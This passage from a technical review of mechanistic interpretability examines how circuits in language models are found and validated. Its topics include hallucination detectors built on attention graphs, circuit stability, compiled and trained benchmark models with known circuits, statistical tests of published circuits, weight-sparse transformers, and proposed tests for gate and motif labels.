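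curvature = d_u · (2 − d_u) + d_v · (2 − d_v)

where d is a node's number of edges. Take two triangles, A–B–C and D–E–F, joined by an edge between C and D. Nodes C and D have three edges each and the others have two. The curvature is 0 for A–B, −3 for A–C and −6 for C–D, so the lowest score identifies the bridge.

But low curvature doesn't always mean a bottleneck. If four tokens are all connected to one another, each has three edges, so every edge scores −6, the same as the bridge. Yet removing any one edge would leave several other routes. The formula counts the connections at each end of an edge but doesn't account for whether they lead to the same place.

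In Llama 3.1 8B, most heads in the last five layers had lower curvature for hallucinated answers than for accurate ones. Mistral 7B showed a similar pattern, but in Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B it was mostly confined to the last layer. For hallucinated answers, tokens attended more to themselves in Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, while attention was more widely spread in Llama and Mistral. Jalilifard and colleagues describe both as impaired context sharing, but this description is hard to refute because it fits opposite patterns. Since the patterns differ between models, a classifier trained on one model might fail on another.

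The detector itself doesn't use curvature, which is slow to compute. It uses two cheaper measures for each head. One, called outgoingness, adds up the attention that the two ends of an edge pay to other tokens. A token's attention weights sum to 1, so this comes to 2 minus the attention that each end pays to itself. It therefore says nothing about how the rest of the graph is connected. The other is the joint entropy of the head's attention, which is higher when attention is more evenly spread. With n tokens,

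joint entropy = log n + average entropy of each token's attention

so the measure includes the length of the text. The researchers call their features independent of response length, but only the number of features is fixed.

The basic detector scored between 73.5 and 85.3 in tests of four models on TruthfulQA and NQ-Open, each at two sampling temperatures (a setting for how random the model's answers are). It beat both baselines in 13 of the 16 comparisons. Its average lead over the better baseline was about 1.3 points.

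These scores can't be compared with those from HalluZig. Both papers tested the same baseline, which uses the eigenvalues of attention graphs, with Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA. It scored 58.9 in one paper and 78.3 to 80.5 in the other. The papers used different models to label the answers and different sampling temperatures, and these choices seem to affect the scores more than the choice between loops and bottlenecks.

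### Stability across related tasks

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, returns to circuits based on ablation. The hypothesis is that a model generalises well if it uses the same circuit for every version of a task. Instead of choosing which edges belong to the circuit, Sun gives each edge e a score,

c(e) = average of [ loss with e ablated − loss of the intact model ]

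and compares two versions of a task by the rank correlation of their scores. A model's stability is the average correlation over pairs of versions, taken for whichever way of dividing the task gives the lowest average.

The main experiment used addition in Gemma 2 2B. Each number had one to eight digits, giving 64 versions of the task. Linking versions with a correlation of at least 0.6 gave about five groups. Sums with a longer first number fell in a different group from sums with a longer second number, even though the order of the numbers doesn't affect the answer. Averaging Sun's results gives an accuracy of 59% when the first number is longer and 51% when the second is. For a six-digit number plus a two-digit number, accuracy was 70%, compared with 47% for the reverse order.

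Group membership predicts accuracy poorly, despite the suggestive match between them. Sums of two numbers of equal length form a single group, but accuracy within it falls from 95% for one-digit numbers to 22% for eight-digit numbers. Some sums in different groups have nearly the same accuracy, such as a three-digit number plus an eight-digit number (33%) and an eight-digit number plus a three-digit number (34%). Number length affects both the circuits and the accuracy, so it could explain much of the association.

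Low accuracy might also make a circuit look unstable, rather than instability causing the errors. If the model can't do a sum, ablating an edge may hardly change its loss, and the ranking of the edges will be mostly noise. The rank correlation is sensitive to this noise because it gives each of the thousands of unimportant edges as much weight as each of the few important ones.

Boolean expressions show another difficulty with the hypothesis. On expressions containing only "not", Phi-1.5 used different circuits with and without parentheses, and adding parentheses reduced its accuracy by 40%. Sun treats this instability as a failure because the parentheses don't change the answer. With "and" and "or", parentheses can change the answer, so Sun treats different circuits as appropriate. Stability therefore predicts success only when a researcher already knows which versions of an expression should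 share a circuit.

In a final experiment, prompting two larger models to reason step by step made their circuits more stable on questions about sports. Sun divided these questions at random, so the result shows that the edge scores varied less between samples, not that the models used the same circuit for different kinds of question. Sun also did not train a classifier to predict accuracy on unseen versions of a task.

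### From prediction to mechanism

The studies tested different alternative explanations. Outperforming a predictor based on confidence is weaker evidence than controlling for confidence, which would require checking whether the graph improves predictions once confidence is known.

| Study | Length or graph size | Model confidence | Difficulty | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | No control; node counts are among the measures | Compared with several confidence scores | Separate scores by number of operators | Changed one feature in each of two problems |
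| Guo and colleagues | Fixed amount of retrieved text | Compared with the model's own judgement | No control | Reweighted attention on 667 questions |
| Zheng and colleagues | Limited to 256–1,024 tokens | Perplexity itself reflects confidence | No control | Zeroed hub coordinates |
| Samaga and colleagues | No control | Compared with the model's own judgement on FAVA | No control | None |
| Jalilifard and colleagues | Fixed number of features, but values depend on length | Compared with variation among repeated answers | No control | None |
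| Sun | Varied deliberately in addition | No control | Changes along with number length | Changed the prompt |

A direct check on the first three columns would be to train one classifier on length, graph size, confidence and difficulty, and another on the same measures plus the wiring. Any improvement in the second classifier on unseen cases would be due to the wiring. None of the six studies reports this comparison. Zhao and colleagues came closest when they removed the wiring measures, which lowered the score on arithmetic by 1.6 points.

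Even if a circuit's shape clearly improved predictions of the model's errors, the shape might not cause those errors. The interventions provide only a little evidence about causation. Some changes to a feature's activity, the attention weights or a set of coordinates affected the model's answers, but no study altered a graph's depth, density or loops, confirmed that the shape had changed, and then measured whether the model made fewer mistakes.

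## How can a classification be tested against a known answer?

Researchers often check a circuit by finding it again with a second method, but agreement is weak evidence because both methods can make the same mistake. For example, EAP and single-edge noising both miss the inputs to an OR gate, so they can agree on a wrong circuit. Conmy and colleagues judged ACDC partly by comparing its results with hand-traced circuits, but this test is not much better because nobody knew whether the hand-traced circuits were right.

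Disagreement is also hard to interpret because, as Méloux and colleagues found, a network can contain several valid circuits. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two true-or-false inputs and six nodes:

| Node | Value |
|---|---|
| v1 | x2 |
| v2 and v3 | x1 |
| v4 and v5 | x1 XOR x2 |
| v6 | 0 |

The output is the exclusive or (XOR) of all six nodes, which always equals x2 because the other terms cancel. Node v1 alone also gives x2, and so do v2 and v4 together. These two circuits share no nodes, both match the network perfectly, and each needs all its nodes. Any pairing of v2 or v3 with v4 or v5 works, so five circuits meet this standard, counting v1. A search that removes one node at a time would find none of them. It would discard v6 and then stop, since removing any of the remaining five nodes changes the output.

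A stronger test needs a model whose circuit researchers know before they start searching.

### Programs compiled into transformers

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, produce such models by translating programs into weights. They write the programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Some operations change the value at each position separately, like an MLP block. Others select certain positions and average their values, like an attention head. The compiler works in six steps:

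1. It represents the program as a graph with one node per operation.
2. It lists the values that each operation could produce.
3. It converts each operation into an MLP block or attention head, using a library of hand-built parts.
4. It assigns these parts to layers so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

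Miller and colleagues use the example of a program that computes the share of "x" characters so far. For the input "xacx", an MLP block marks the positions as 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The circuit consists of that MLP block and that head. The compiled model also has an attention layer before them and an MLP layer after them, but neither does anything.

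ACDC recovered this circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues used matching ablations. However, compiled models are unusually easy to search because most of their weights and activations are zero and no two variables share a direction.

### Trained models with a set circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made the test more realistic by training new transformers to follow known circuits. They assigned each step of a compiled program to a head or MLP block in a transformer with spare heads, then trained it towards three goals:

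- The model should give the right answer on normal inputs.
- Copying an assigned part's activation from one input into a run on another should change the output exactly as the same swap does in the program.
- Copying in the activation of an unassigned part should leave the answer unchanged.

They added the last goal to an existing method. Without it, unassigned parts still affected the output, so the intended circuit wasn't the whole circuit. When the goal was included, the 16 main models passed both swap tests on every validation input. Their weight distribution was also much closer to that of normally trained models than Tracr's was.

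Of the 86 models in the full collection, 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified IOI circuit with three steps. Even in these models, which parts appear to matter depends somewhat on the type of ablation. Under mean ablation, only the assigned parts affected the output, but under zero ablation some unassigned parts did too. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this may mean the intended circuits are not entirely correct.

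### How well do search methods recover the known circuits?

On the 16 main models, Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC did significantly better than every other method they tested except EAP-IG. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), Tan, Maynard and colleagues later reran these methods on 16 models, 15 of them from InterpBench. They also trained a graph neural network on the known circuits of 25 other models to predict which edges belong to a circuit.

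The methods score very well on AUROC, which measures how well they rank true edges above false ones. The graph network's median was 0.946, and EAP-IG's was higher. The methods do much worse when each may keep no more edges than the true circuit has. The first two columns of results give medians under that limit. The last column gives the average circuit–model distance (CMD) from MIB, where zero is best.

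| Method | True edges recovered | Selected edges that are true | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 56% | 71% | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 58% | 58% | 0.054 |
| EAP | 59% | 60% | 0.168 |
| Learned edge masks | 47% | 50% | 0.047 |
| Graph network | 46% | 53% | 0.179 |

AUROC can be high even when a method misses many of a circuit's edges, because true edges are rare. Suppose a model has 262 edges and 15 belong to the circuit. A method ranks 8 true edges first, then 7 false ones, then the remaining 7 true ones. Only 49 of the 3,705 pairs of a true and a false edge are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.987. But only 8 of the top 15 edges, or 53%, are true.

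Reproducing the model's behaviour also doesn't guarantee finding the right edges. Learned masks had a much better CMD than EAP but recovered fewer true edges, so a researcher who measured only faithfulness would prefer the method that was worse at finding the circuit.

Results from the graph network are some evidence that wiring is informative. When Tan and colleagues removed the links that let the network share information between connected edges, the median share of true edges it recovered fell from 46% to 30%. No test model had the same program or circuit as a training model, so the network was not simply recognising circuits from training.

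Success on these models may not carry over to ordinary language models. Each benchmark model is tiny and runs one algorithm, whereas a language model uses the same parts for many tasks. The training also discourages backup parts, because a part that restored the original answer after a swap would make the model's output differ from the program's. The circuits are also less varied than the number of models suggests. Tan and colleagues excluded 48 of the 84 program-based models they considered because the circuits in those 48 duplicated those of eight others.

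Failure on these models may not carry over to ordinary models either. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find circuits in these models won't give faithful results in the most capable ones. But they also found very small gradients in their models, possibly because they had trained them to perfect scores. Such small gradients could hurt plain EAP, but ordinary models don't have this problem, and plain EAP was competitive on MIB.

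### Statistical tests of published circuits

Nobody has an answer key for GPT-2 small, but researchers can still check whether a proposed circuit has the properties that a correct one should have. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three of these into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence** tests whether the circuit preserves the behaviour. The circuit and the model should each score higher than the other on about half the prompts. The test allows the circuit's share to be anywhere from 40% to 60%.
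- **Independence** tests whether the behaviour is located in the circuit. Once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's scores should have no statistical relationship with the full model's scores.
- **Minimality** tests for unnecessary edges. The researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and measure the change in the score. Repeating this shows how much a useless edge typically matters. An edge of the real circuit should matter more than most of these.

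They applied the tests to two Tracr models and to four circuits that people had found in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled programs are a positive control, showing that a correct circuit can pass the tests. The two circuits from GPT-2 small, IOI and Greater-Than, failed every test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about 50% of the Greater-Than circuit's edges with little effect on faithfulness.

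Both circuits were still more faithful than most random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. For all four circuits from trained models, removing the circuit also did more damage than removing a random set of the same number of edges from outside it.

The equivalence test measures how often the circuit scores higher than the model, but not by how much. A circuit that scored 0.001 below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass. A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test if the researchers find no significant violation, but they did not measure how often the tests miss one. The results also depend on the ablation method. With counterfactual ablation, removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model, but this did not happen with zero ablation.

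Hadad and colleagues have since replaced sampled prompts with proofs. They combine a network and its circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verification program then tries to prove that

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

for every input z within a chosen distance of an example, where f_C is the circuit's output, f_G is the network's, and δ is the largest gap allowed. Their circuits stayed close to the network across much larger regions than circuits from sampling, which could fail after tiny changes to the input. The experiments used standard vision models, so it isn't clear whether such proofs are feasible for language models.

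### Training models to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed how they trained small transformers to make circuits easier to find. They trained the models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

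They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they used learned masks to find the smallest set of nodes that reached a target loss, replacing each other node with its average value. At the same loss, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model of similar overall ability.

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP block flags the position of the opening quotation mark and encodes whether it is single or double. A later attention head attends to that position and copies the quote type, which determines the closing mark.

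Gao and colleagues tested whether a circuit was sufficient for a task by ablating everything outside it and checking that the circuit could still do the task. They tested whether it was necessary by ablating only the circuit, which severely hurt performance.

The most convincing test was a prediction about new inputs. One circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. If this description is right, an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the model close a simple list with two brackets, and a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model use only one. The full model made both mistakes, which ablation scores alone would not have revealed.

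Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the approach to reach the most capable models. For a fixed total number of parameters, making the weights sparser also made the model worse at predicting code. In early experiments, they trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones to help interpret the ordinary ones. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model's prediction shifted as expected.

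### Causal scrubbing, and a challenge from 2026

Gao and colleagues tested their circuits by replacing the supposedly irrelevant parts with averages. They acknowledge that the circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022. This test treats an explanation as a claim about which activations are interchangeable. For example, if a node records only whether a string began with a single or double quotation mark, replacing its activation with one from any other text whose string began with the same mark shouldn't change the model's predictions. Replacing the activations of supposedly irrelevant parts with those from any text shouldn't change them either. If the predictions get worse, the node carries other information or a supposedly irrelevant part matters.

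Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and reproduced most of the findings on circuit size. But the same pruning method could also find circuits for behaviour the model did not have. In a nonsense task, the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95% of these prompts right. The circuit for a sensible task about pronouns had about 10 nodes. Some nodes also had a different role in the pruned circuit than in the full model.

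Drori then tested whether circuits generalise like the model they came from. In prompts such as "when Mary was at the store, John urged her", the pronoun refers to the first person. If the two people always have opposite genders, a circuit can succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the pronoun that doesn't fit the second person. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender prompts. Drori ran the pruning 100 times using only opposite-gender prompts. Of the 77 runs that reached the target loss, many found circuits that were almost always wrong on same-gender prompts.

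Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, not that sparse training is a bad idea. The experiments used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, but Drori suggests that mean ablation might have been more faithful. A commenter on the post offers the explanation that a search over thousands of nodes can ablate important ones whose effects happen to cancel. The commenter recommends ablating random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the unwanted nodes, which would make such cancellation harder to exploit.

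Another 2026 study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, uses an automated pipeline of language models to test whether individual weights make sense across the whole training distribution, rather than on a chosen task.

### Testing AND, OR and ADDER labels

Small circuits and high faithfulness don't show that a classification is right. A better approach is to make the labels predict the result of a new experiment. Chen and colleagues came close when they removed pairs of edges in the IOI circuit to check their gate labels. A stricter version would fix the predictions in advance and test them on new prompts:

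1. Choose pairs of edges that enter the same component. This excludes consecutive links in a chain, which can look like AND pairs.
2. On one set of prompts, label each pair by noising and denoising its edges one at a time.
3. Write down the predicted effect of removing both edges.
4. On new prompts with different wording, remove each edge alone and then both.

Let D1 and D2 be the drops in the logit difference from removing each edge alone, and D12 the drop from removing both. In these terms, the interaction I defined earlier is

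I = D1 + D2 − D12

which is positive for an AND pair, negative for an OR pair and zero for an ADDER. Tan and colleagues use the same quantity for pairs of edges. They show that when two edges enter the same component and their changes are small,

I ≈ Δ1ᵀ · Q · Δ2

where Δ1 and Δ2 are the changes in what the edges carry, and Q describes how the slope of the score changes with the component's input. EAP assumes that the slope is constant, which would make Q zero, so its scores can't provide these labels.

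The predictions follow from the definitions of the gates. Removing an AND pair should do only as much damage as removing its more important edge alone. The damage from removing an ADDER pair should equal the sum of the damage from removing each edge alone. The damage from removing an OR pair should roughly match the gain from restoring one of its edges in a corrupted run. The researcher needs a margin for noise, here 0.10, so a pair counts as an ADDER if I is between −0.10 and 0.10. The numbers in this example are invented.

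| Label | Predicted D12 | D1 and D2 on new prompts | D12 on new prompts | I | Behaves as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.48 and 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.35 | AND |
| OR | 0.60 | 0.04 and 0.06 | 0.52 | −0.42 | OR |
| ADDER | 0.50 | 0.28 and 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.20 | AND |

The first two labels are right and the third is wrong. Repeating this for 120 pairs might give the following confusion table, again with invented numbers.

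| Label | Behaves as AND | Behaves as OR | Behaves as ADDER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 20 | 1 | 9 | 30 |
| OR | 1 | 11 | 8 | 20 |
| ADDER | 9 | 6 | 55 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 18 | 72 | 120 |

The labels are right for 86 of the 120 pairs, or 72%. If labels and behaviour were unrelated, the same totals would still give an expected agreement of

(30 × 30 + 20 × 18 + 70 × 72) / 120² = 44%

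Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the labels achieve, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here it is (0.717 − 0.4375) / (1 − 0.4375) = 0.50. Calling every pair an ADDER would be right 60% of the time, so the labels improve on this simpler baseline by only 12 percentage points.

Shuffling the labels would test whether this result could be due to chance. But OR edges have small individual effects by definition, so the labels might predict joint damage only because they reflect the size of those effects. Shuffling only among pairs with similar individual effects would control for this. Pairs that share an edge are not independent, so the uncertainty estimate should treat all the pairs entering one component as a group.

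Running the whole procedure on a compiled or trained model with known gates would also help. If the procedure can't recover the labels there, a poor score on a language model wouldn't show that the taxonomy is wrong. Bayat Makou and colleagues used this logic when they checked their transfer tests on small models that had learned two known rules.

### Testing communities and motifs

The same design can test a division of heads into communities. A researcher could ablate each community on one set of texts and record which of several behaviours this damages most. With five communities and five behaviours, the researcher would predict a different behaviour for each community, then ablate the communities on new texts and count how many predictions hold. Random matching would get all five right once in 120 tries on average. The researcher could also randomly regroup the heads within each layer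 and repeat both stages, to see whether the communities matter beyond their depth in the model. *The Communication Map* compares ablating one community in GPT-2 small with ablating random heads from the same layers, but only for copying.

For motifs, a researcher could test whether a pattern labeled from an attribution graph is a chain or a feedforward loop. In both, A affects C through B, but only the loop also has a direct route from A to C. If B is held fixed, changing A should therefore affect C in a loop but not in a chain. The researcher would run this test in the original model on new prompts, then use a confusion table to compare each label with whether C changed by more than a threshold set in advance. Attention should run normally, because freezing it could hide a route from A to C.

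Motif labels especially need to be checked against known circuits. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) uses a small Boolean model with a known circuit to show that a cross-layer transcoder can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of single-step connections that gives the same output. A real chain from A through B to C could then appear in the graph as a direct edge from A to C. Holding B fixed in the original model would reveal the mistake, because changing A would no longer affect C.
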